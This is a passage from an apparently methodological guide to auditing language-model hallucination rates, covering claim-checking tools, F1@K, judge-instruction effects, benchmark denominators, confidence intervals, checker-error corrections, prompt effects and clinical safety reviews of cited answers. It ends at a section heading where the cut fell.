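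SAFE and VeriScore can check answers on almost any subject, but they read only the short snippets in search results. Snippets are often enough to check a birthplace or a date. A specialist claim may depend on a dose, a patient group or an exception that appears elsewhere on the page, in a table or behind a paywall. For example, a snippet might say that doctors avoid metformin in kidney disease without giving the cut-off of 30. The checker would then find no support for a claim that states the cut-off, although the full page confirms it.

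A snippet can also make a false claim look true. If it includes the finding that a drug worked but not the fact that the trial included only adults, the checker may accept a claim that the drug works in children. Opening the full page, as HalluHard's judge does, can prevent both errors.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

A model can get a perfect share of supported claims by making one safe claim and stopping. F1@K, which SAFE's developers introduced, therefore also rewards answers for the amount of supported information they contain. If an answer has N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

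precision = S / N

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims the auditor expects from a full answer. If an answer has 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and K is 32, precision is 16/20 = 0.80 and recall is 16/32 = 0.50. F1@K is 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30, or 0.62.

The next table compares this answer with a shorter and a longer one, again with K = 32.

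| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 60 | 32 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The longest answer gets the highest F1@K score despite its 28 unsupported claims, so F1@K is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. To measure how often claims lack support, an auditor should report 1 minus precision, which is 0%, 20% and 47% for these three answers.

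The score also depends on K. With K = 19, the answer with 16 supported claims would score 0.82 instead of 0.62. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so adding a few models that make many claims per answer can lower the scores of all the others. Recall here also gives every supported claim equal weight, so 16 trivial claims count as much as 16 that a doctor needs.

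### Checking claims against survey papers

Web pages are a weak standard for scientific claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (June 2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues compared a web check with one based on the scientific literature while studying whether extra training on scientific papers makes a model more reliable.

The team collected 500 concepts in each of five areas: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social sciences, and arts and humanities. Most came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, but the humanities concepts came from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. Eighteen models each wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on every concept and then listed references for it. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and most answered closed-book. The team paired each scientifically trained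 model with the general model it was built on.

VeriScore's extraction model split the paragraphs into claims. The team then checked the claims in two ways:

- An open version of FActScore searched the full text of the survey papers and calculated the share of claims they supported, with a penalty for short answers.
- VeriScore searched Google for pages from the past year and calculated F1@K with K = 19. To save money, the team used it on only eight models.

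| Model | Survey papers | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.661 | 0.728 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.656 | 0.662 |
| SciTulu 70B (scientific version of Tulu 2) | 0.655 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.604 |
| OpenScholar 8B (scientific version of Llama 3.1) | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.580 | 0.548 |

The scientific models did worse overall on both checks, but the results varied between pairs. OpenScholar scored below Llama 3.1 on the survey papers and above it on the web, so which of them looks more reliable depends on the evidence used. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, the two scores were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.22.

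Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute this weak correlation mainly to the two checks' different sources of evidence. Their different formulas probably contribute too, since only the web score includes recall. Scoring both checks by precision alone would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the evidence.

Neither source of evidence is complete. A survey paper may omit a true claim, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that a third of the claims were false. Limiting the web search to the past year avoids outdated pages but excludes most of the scientific literature, including the papers that first established well-known results.

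The team also checked for overconfidence. The scientific models gave lower probabilities to the words they wrote, which suggests less certainty, yet their wording was more assertive. Assertive wording was unrelated to either factual score, so an auditor can't use a model's tone to decide which claims to check.

Models that gave more real references did not always make better-supported claims. Sonar, which searches the web, scored highest for real references but lowest for claims that the survey papers supported.

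In a small trial, the automatic checks agreed only modestly with human experts' judgments. Human annotators also had trouble agreeing on which scientific claims needed checking. An auditor therefore needs to test both the extraction step and the final verdicts against human-labelled examples.

### No evidence or contrary evidence?

VeriScore labels a claim as unsupported whether the search found nothing relevant or found evidence against it. These outcomes should have separate labels, because a limited search can easily miss evidence for a true claim.

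Suppose a source contradicts one of the four unsupported claims in the 20-claim example, and the search found nothing on the other three. Then 5% of the claims are contradicted and 20% are unsupported. If the verdicts are right, between 5% and 20% of the claims are false. Publishing only the 20% figure would hide this uncertainty.

Contradicted claims should count as errors once the auditor has confirmed that the opposing source is reliable and current. An old Cochrane review might contradict a claim that the latest version supports. If good sources disagree, the auditor should label the claim disputed.

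Missing evidence should count against a claim only when the model was supposed to rely solely on a supplied text, such as a patient's record, or when a true claim would almost certainly have left a record in the place searched. For example, a claim that a regulator approved a drug in 2024 is probably false if the drug is missing from the regulator's complete list of approvals. A failed web search for a rare side effect is much weaker evidence, because the only report may be behind a paywall.

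### How much depends on the labelling instruction

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when a judge model treats missing support as hallucination. Three small models answered 300 general-knowledge questions, giving 900 answers. Each question had a short reference answer.

One person labelled all 900 answers, looking up facts elsewhere when the reference answer was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 90.3% (Cohen's kappa 0.81). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, but accepted true details that were not in the reference.

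The team then gave seven judge models different instructions. The strict instruction defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer did not support. The factual instruction used the same definition as the human annotators.

To see where the two differ, suppose the question is how much aspirin a day lowers the risk of preeclampsia, and the reference answer is "81 milligrams".

| Answer | Hallucinated under the strict instruction? | Hallucinated under the factual instruction? |
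|---|---|---|
| 81 milligrams | No | No |
| 81 milligrams, started after week 12 (a true addition) | Yes | No |
| 81 milligrams, a use dating from 1887 (a false addition) | Yes | Yes |
| 325 milligrams | Yes | Yes |
| It depends on the patient | Yes | No |
| I'm not sure | No | No |

GPT-5.4's verdicts varied greatly with the instruction it was given. The percentages below are the shares of each model's 300 answers labelled as hallucinated, calculated from the study's error counts.

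| Who labelled the answers | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, strict instruction | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual instruction | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict instruction | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual instruction | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.4 accepted three of Mistral's 300 answers under the strict instruction and 124 of the same 300 under the factual instruction. The 40-point difference in the hallucination rate therefore came entirely from how GPT-5.4 judged the answers.

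Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less. It apparently accepted many true additions even when it was instructed not to, but the study does not establish why. An auditor therefore can't tell from the instruction alone which definition a judge will apply, and should compare the judge's labels with some human ones.

Two further tests support the explanation that extra details in the answers caused the false alarms. In the first, removing these details from a set of answers reduced the share of acceptable answers that the strict instruction rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%. The second tried a more detailed version of the strict instruction and a shorter version of the factual one with GPT-5 mini. The definition made a clear difference to agreement with the human labels, but the amount of detail in the instruction did not.

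Llama 3 8B was a weak judge even with the factual instruction, which was the better one. It missed 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that the human annotator had marked as hallucinated.

Specialist answers are probably harder to label than the ones in this study, because they are usually longer. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, or about 25 words. For complete answers of at least 96 tokens, they disagreed on 18% to 19%.

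### Should a vague answer count?

The factual instruction includes the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." An incomplete or evasive answer can be wrong without being a hallucination, unless it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. In the aspirin example, "It depends on the patient" doesn't give the dose, but it passes because of this rule.

The rule makes sense for an audit of invented facts, since a vague answer gives the reader no false number to act on. But it lets a model lower its hallucination rate by answering vaguely, just as it can avoid fabricated references by citing only "guidelines". An auditor who adopts the rule should publish the number of vague answers next to the hallucination rate.

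Annotators may also disagree about which answers are vague. "A high dose" gives no number, but it contradicts a reference answer of 81 milligrams, so under the rule it should count as a hallucination. A hurried annotator might miss this. Auditors should settle a few such cases before labelling begins.

### How refusals enter the rate

A model that says "I don't know" makes no false claim about the subject, but scoring systems differ in how they count this reply. Valjakka and colleagues count it as an answer without a hallucination, so every refusal lowers the hallucination rate. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. F1@K gives a refusal zero because it contains no supported claims, the same score it gives an answer whose claims are all unsupported.

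AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models closed-book. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version 1.1 has 3,000 questions in areas including health, law, science and software engineering. GPT-5.6 Luna grades each reply against a reference answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

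Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

h = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. A model that knows a great deal can therefore have a high rate if it guesses at the few questions it cannot answer.

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8/(8+2), or 80%. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, so its rate is 16/(16+64), or 20%, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers.

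To find the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, multiply its hallucination rate by the share it did not get right:

w = h × (1 − a)

Here a is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original 6,000 questions. The hallucination rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions the model did not get right, so the model gave a wrong answer to 23.8% of all questions (72.6% of 32.8%).

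Fable 5.1 also attempted 93.4% of the questions, which makes it possible to reconstruct the full results. For every 1,000 questions, they come to about:

| Grade | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 672 |
| Incorrect | 238 |
| Partial | 24 |
| Not attempted | 66 |

The published hallucination rate is 72.6%, which is the 238 wrong answers divided by the 328 questions without a correct answer. An auditor could instead divide by all 1,000 questions (23.8%) or by the 934 attempted (25.5%).

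The conversion also makes changes between models easier to interpret. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was 9 percentage points higher, but the share of all questions it answered wrongly rose by less than 2 points.

This denominator is easy to misreport. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of total answers because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (88% of the remaining 46%). Claude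 Opus 4.5, with an accuracy of 43% and a rate of 58%, answered about 33% wrongly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. On the same questions, *AA-Omniscience* later listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. Scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with these because that version uses a different set of questions.

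Claude Fable 5.2 now leads version 1.1 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the 57% could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. A model's share of wrong answers cannot exceed its hallucination rate, so both gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. They also answered fewer questions correctly. Neither can have got more than about 66% right, or it would have been among the top three on net score.

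The choice between Fable and Gemini depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A clinician checking a dose may prefer the model that declines more often, while a researcher who will verify everything may prefer the one that gives more correct answers. The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to choose between them. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, but it probably declined to answer most of them.

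## How far can a measured hallucination rate be trusted?

An audit checks only a sample of what a model could write, so other questions would have produced a different hallucination rate. Auditors can express this uncertainty as an interval around the rate. The usual formula for the interval treats citations as independent and every verdict as correct, which makes most published rates look more precise than they are.

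### When an audit finds no hallucinations

In the life cycle assessment audit, reviewers marked no citations as hallucinated for some models. Donaldson and colleagues reason that detecting a hallucination rate of H takes at least 1/H citations, so they put these models' rates below about 10%.

By this rule, an auditor needs at least ten citations to detect a hallucination rate of 10%. But ten citations from a model with that rate will contain no hallucinations 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, an auditor needs 29 citations with no hallucinations, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The audit's citation counts varied widely between models, so the 10% limit may hold for some models and not for others.

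A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer for larger samples. If n citations contain no hallucination, the rate is probably below 3/n.

| Citations, none hallucinated | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 47 | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Two of these rows match the hypospadias audit, where none of Gemini's 5 references and none of OpenEvidence's 47 were fabricated. Gemini's true fabrication rate could still be as high as 45%.

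*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The same question applies to citations, because a reviewer who only checks whether a reference looks plausible will find few fabricated ones.

The most common 95% interval is

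p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of items. When p is 0% or 100%, the interval has no width, as if the auditor were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for samples smaller than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

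They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the hypospadias audit, four of Zhipu Qingyan's five traceable references were fabricated. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 45% to 115%, but a rate cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%. Five references are therefore enough to show that the model often fabricates references, but too few to estimate the rate precisely.

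### Why a hundred citations can count as 45

These formulas assume that citations are independent. Citations in the same answer usually aren't, because a model that has learned the literature on a question is likely to get several references right, and one that hasn't may invent them all. Checking five references from one answer therefore provides less information than checking one reference from each of five answers.

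Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of citations per answer, and ρ measures how alike citations from the same answer are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than citations from different answers, and 1 if every answer's citations are either all sound or all fabricated. Dividing the number of citations by D gives the number of independent citations that would be equally informative. With five citations per answer and a ρ of 0.3, D is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 100 citations are as informative as about 45 independent ones. Matching the 29 clean citations in the earlier example would then take about 64 clean citations, or 13 answers.

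A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for references. Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four closed-book models 144 questions and usually got five references per answer. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, which keeps references from the same answer together. The widths of the intervals for the share of references that exist imply a ρ of about 0.16 for Claude Sonnet and 0.30 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 716 references give about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

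However, their intervals for unresolved references look wrong. Since the existing, fabricated and unresolved shares always add up to 1, the interval for the unresolved share should be no wider than the other two combined. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 16.7 percentage points wide, while the other two are 4.1 and 8.4, or 12.5 combined. The mistake makes the unresolved shares look less certain than they are.

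If answers contain different numbers of citations, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests setting m to the average when the numbers are similar, or to the largest to be cautious. It reports that ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20, though much higher values occur.

The effect can be larger in other tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) with and without an adjustment for related questions. In DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjustment made the standard error about three times as large. At that ratio, a test needs about nine times as many questions to reach the precision implied by the unadjusted standard error.

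Asking each question several times reduces the random variation between a model's answers, but not the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions. In an example where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

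Corrections for related items are also unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a test of language models' cultural values, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. The hypospadias audit had only ten questions, so even a corrected interval would probably be too narrow.

### Averaging citations or answers

A rate also depends on how the auditor combines answers. In the earlier example, one answer has a single citation, which is invented, and another has nine real ones. Pooling all ten citations gives a rate of 10%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 50%.

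The article on the life cycle audit gives a formula for the per-answer average but describes a pooled calculation. Without the underlying data, readers can't tell which method produced the article's highest rate of 40%.

The pooled rate is right for estimating how many references in a large collection are fabricated. The per-answer average keeps a few long answers from dominating the result, as Google's deep research agent dominated the result in the audit of web links.

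Neither figure measures how often a reader will receive an answer with at least one fabricated reference. Zhao, Tang and Qian's program labelled 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's references as fabricated when the prompt set no special conditions. With five references per answer, the share of answers containing a fabricated reference would be about 16% if every reference in an affected answer were fabricated, and about 57% if fabricated references were spread independently. A reader who relies on whole answers needs this share, and an auditor can calculate it directly from the same records.

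### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the checking. To test the program that matches references to database records, Zhao, Tang and Qian looked up 100 references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, an index of computer science papers. The table compares the program's labels with the human verdicts.

| Program's label | Human: existing | Human: unresolved | Human: fabricated | Total |
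|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 31 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Unresolved | 4 | 15 | 16 | 35 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 2 | 29 | 33 |

The program and the human checkers agreed on 75 of the 100 references (Cohen's kappa 0.63). Most disagreements were in the middle row, where 16 of the 35 references the program couldn't resolve were fabricated and 4 were real.

An auditor can use each row to correct a model's results. For Claude Sonnet with no special conditions, the program's shares were 0.381 existing, 0.462 unresolved and 0.157 fabricated. Splitting each share in the same proportions as the hand-checked sample gives:

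| Program's label | Share | Existing | Unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 0.462 | 0.053 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| Fabricated | 0.157 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| Corrected total | 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The correction raises the fabricated share from 0.157 to 0.35. Zhao, Tang and Qian make a similar adjustment but redistribute only the unresolved references, which would give 0.37.

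### Does the correction apply to every model?

This row-by-row correction assumes that each label means the same thing for every model and prompt. For example, it assumes that 16 out of every 35 unresolved references are fabricated, whether the answers come from Claude Sonnet or a small open model.

Even if a program's error rates stay the same, the share of its unresolved references that are fabricated depends on the mix of real and fabricated references it checks. For example, a program might fail to resolve 30% of real references and 40% of fabricated ones. If 80% of a model's references are real, a quarter of the unresolved ones will be fabricated. If only 20% are real, that share rises to 84%.

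Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that corrections of this kind are biased when the hand-checked sample and the new answers contain different shares of correct items. Their method instead assumes that the checker's error rate on correct items and its error rate on incorrect items are each the same in both sets. As long as that holds, the method remains accurate when the share of correct items changes.

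Applying their approach to Claude Sonnet gives a very different result. It first requires weighting the hand-checked sample to match the whole study, in which the program labelled about 12% of references existing, 51% unresolved and 37% fabricated. The sample's roughly equal row totals suggest that the researchers sampled similar numbers from each label. After weighting, the program would label 59% of real references existing, 30% unresolved and 11% fabricated. The mix that best fits Claude Sonnet's labels is then about 64% existing, 26% unresolved and 10% fabricated.

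So the same 100 hand checks give a fabricated share of either 35% or 10%, depending on the assumption. The 10% estimate is uncertain too, because it depends heavily on six real references that the program failed to recognise. It could be too low if Claude Sonnet gives more accurate details than the other models, because the program would then recognise more of its real references and the corrected share of existing references would be less than 0.64.

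The best solution is to hand-check a random sample of references from the same model and prompt. The row-by-row correction then needs no assumption about other models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use this method with answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. They check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The estimate is sound even if the model's confidence is misplaced, because people decide which answers are correct.

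The error also depends on how the auditor divides the hand checks between groups. In simulations with 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got more.

### How precise is a corrected rate?

When a checker has only two labels, pass and fail, the correction of Lee and colleagues reduces to one formula:

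h = (u − f) / (d − f)

Here u is the share of the model's references that fail, f is the share of real references that fail, and d is the share of fabricated references that fail. The simpler formula for a check on known references sets d to 1. If 30% of a model's references fail, along with 5% of real ones and 90% of fabricated ones, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.25 / 0.85, or 29%. The simpler formula gives 26%.

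The auditor has to estimate f and d from a limited number of hand checks, which adds uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[u(1 − u)/n + h²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − h)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of references the program checks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fabricated and real references in the hand-checked sample. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin on each side of the estimate.

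Suppose the program checks 1,000 references, and the auditor has used 100 hand-checked references, 50 fabricated and 50 real, to estimate how often it makes mistakes. The margin around the 29% is then about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points from the simple formula, which ignores checking errors. Running the program on a million references would only reduce the margin to about 5.8 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 hand checks.

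An auditor might therefore do better to use those hand checks directly on the model's answers, without an automatic judge. Choi and colleagues tested this with eight models, each judging the other seven models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A corrected estimate would have needed fewer human checks than checking the answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings in a second test that used questions about images.

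A judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use for estimating a hallucination rate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as having people check the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. For the same reason, high agreement figures such as those for HalluHard's judge don't show whether a judge is good at catching errors.

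These results come from exam questions and may not apply to references, which are often easier to check. By Choi and colleagues' formula, if 29% of references are fabricated, using a program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of real ones could reduce the number of human checks to about 40% of what direct checking requires. This estimate excludes the work of finding enough real and fabricated references to test the program.

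### How much the prompt changes the rate

Even a precise rate applies only to the kind of request the auditor made. Zhao, Tang and Qian put the same 144 questions to each model with five different prompts:

- **Baseline:** write a paragraph with five references.
- **Recent publications:** cite only work from a set period ending in 2025, typically about five years long.
- **Survey:** review several approaches to the subject and give eight references.
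- **Non-disclosure:** don't claim access to memorised training documents.
- **Combined:** follow all of these special conditions, with eight references.

The table shows the share of references that the program labelled as existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.381 | 0.235 |
| Recent publications | 0.119 | 0.019 |
| Survey | 0.475 | 0.203 |
| Non-disclosure | 0.349 | 0.175 |
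| Combined | 0.106 | 0.005 |

When Claude Sonnet was asked for recent publications, the share of its references that actually existed fell by more than two-thirds. The models nearly always gave years within the required period, so checking only the dates would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had expected the models to know less about recent work. Gaps in the databases could also explain some of the fall, but probably not all.

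The checking errors described above can't explain a fall this large. The share of Claude Sonnet's references that exist drops from 0.43 to 0.20 with the row-by-row correction and from 0.64 to 0.19 with Lee and colleagues' method.

Testing models with different prompts can also reverse their ranking. Claude Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on every prompt, but its result on the prompt for recent publications was worse than GPT-4o's result on the baseline prompt. A reader comparing two audits that used these different prompts could therefore conclude that GPT-4o was more reliable.

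The survey prompt raised the share of Claude Sonnet's references that exist. GPT-4o's share fell slightly, but that could be due to chance. An auditor therefore can't convert rates from one prompt to another by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The model's settings can also affect the measured rate. Zhao, Tang and Qian set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Miller advises against lowering it just to make results more stable, because this can change the average score. In one of Miller's invented examples, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

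### What a report has to state

If two models answer the same questions, an auditor should compare them question by question. Both models will probably find some questions harder than others, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 2.5 percentage points and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. Treating the results as unrelated would give 3.5. A gap of 6 points between the models would then be clear in the question-by-question comparison but could be due to chance in the other.

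Readers usually have to compare rates from separate audits, which is only possible if each report states:

- **Model version:** the exact name of the version and any settings, such as temperature. "Claude Sonnet" could mean several models.
- **Date:** when the model answered and when the auditor checked the answers.
- **Search access:** whether the model could search the web or read supplied documents.
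- **Prompt:** the full wording, including how many references it asked for and any limits on their dates.
- **Item counted:** whether the rate is for references, links, claims or whole answers, and what makes one of them hallucinated.
- **Denominator:** whether it includes unresolved references, generic citations and refusals, and whether the rate is pooled or averaged by answer.
- **Interval:** a 95% interval that allows for related items, with the number of questions, answers and items behind it.
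- **Checking errors:** the full table comparing the checker's labels with human verdicts, and which models and prompts the hand-checked sample came from. An agreement percentage alone isn't enough to correct the rate.

A short report of Claude Sonnet's baseline result might read: "Without search and at temperature zero, the model answered 144 questions with five references each. A database check labelled 15.7% of the 720 references as fabricated (95% interval 12.6% to 19.0%) and left 46.2% unresolved." The article provides all of this, but it gives the exact model version only in a separate data package and doesn't include the dates of the answers.

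## What can an answer with sound references still get wrong?

Even an exact fabrication rate doesn't show whether an answer's advice is safe. An answer can cite real papers that support every sentence and still mislead, for example because the papers are out of date or better studies disagree with them. Kang and colleagues tested this directly in their hypospadias study by having clinicians look for dangerous advice in the same answers whose references the team had checked.

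### A safety audit of 50 answers

Eight reviewers read all 50 answers, ten from each of five systems, without knowing which system had written them. Seven were senior paediatric urologists. The eighth, a less senior clinician, compared the answers with the 2025 European guidelines. Each reviewer rated every answer as safe or as having a mild, moderate or severe problem. Any rating other than "safe" counted as a flag, worth 1 point if mild, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe.

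| System | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 2 | 9 | 9 | 33 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were verifiable, yet it had the worst safety score and five of the nine severe flags. Gemini, whose citations were mostly generic, had the best safety score. DeepSeek fabricated a third of its references but received no severe flags.

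The severe flags concerned five answers, three of them from OpenEvidence:

- It recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for boys with distal hypospadias, the milder form. The guidelines reserve hormones for certain more serious cases and for boys with a very small penis.
- When a parent asked about trouble urinating after the operation, it gave an academic list of possible causes. It did not treat the problem as a possible emergency, such as a blocked catheter.
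- It understated how long a full recovery takes.

ChatGPT-4o advised leaving a catheter in for about 24 weeks, whereas the guidelines mention a few weeks at most. Zhipu Qingyan recommended routine X-ray examinations of the urethra three and six months after surgery. These examinations are invasive and expose the child to radiation. The guidelines recommend a non-invasive test of urine flow instead.

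Reviewers also objected to OpenEvidence's answer about success rates, which gave a reoperation rate of 51.8% without explaining that the figure came from complex repeat operations. The figure may be accurate for those patients but could still badly mislead a parent whose son is about to have a first operation.

### How much do the flags prove?

The article describes agreement between reviewers as strong, because four of the five answers each received a severe flag from more than one reviewer. But there were only nine flags in total, so those four answers received exactly two each and the fifth received one. For each answer, at least six of the eight reviewers therefore gave a rating below severe. The ranking doesn't depend on these flags, though. Without them, OpenEvidence would still have the highest score, 43, followed by Zhipu Qingyan with 27.

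As Kang and colleagues point out, a system can avoid flags by giving evasive answers with little information. That probably doesn't explain Gemini's low score, because experts and caregivers both ranked its answers first. Caregivers who explained their rankings mentioned the level of detail more often than anything else.

The test may have been unfair to OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, because a list of possible causes might help a doctor who already knows when to act. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated about 88% of OpenEvidence's answers to clinical questions as completely or almost entirely accurate. The article also describes two other 2026 evaluations that reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence is better than leading general models.

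Kang and colleagues tested the free versions of five systems on 6 April 2025, with ten questions about one condition. Five systems are too few to show whether better references tend to accompany safer or more dangerous advice. The audit shows only that verifiable references and dangerous advice can occur together. The reason is unclear because the team checked whether OpenEvidence's references were real but did not report whether they supported the advice reviewers flagged. The sources may have been unsuitable, or OpenEvidence may have misreported them.

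### Old and retracted sources

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) treat whether a source exists and supports a claim as a separate question from whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Adequacy depends partly on the study's design, its age and the people it covered.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outdated treatment advice is harder to detect when a model backs it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A reader who opens the source will find that it supports the answer, and will have to look for a newer guideline to discover the problem.

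A retraction should be easier to spot, because the journal has publicly withdrawn the paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They gave each tool keywords for each paper's subject and asked for an overview and relevant articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace, a tool designed for researchers, did so in 8.

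These rates may be higher than in everyday use, since ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers on record. But a tool also did well on this test if it failed to find the paper.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that problem more clearly. The team gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and left out the retraction in more than a third of those answers. Grok 3 used them in 69 and left out the retraction in more than half. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, so an auditor who counted only retracted sources would have ranked it first, even though it fabricated references in 82 of its answers.

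Asking a closed-book model whether a paper has been retracted is not a good safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the replies stated that the article had not been retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking Crossref or PubMed's retraction notices instead. A program that already looks up references there could do this with little extra work.

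### Weak studies and the wrong patients

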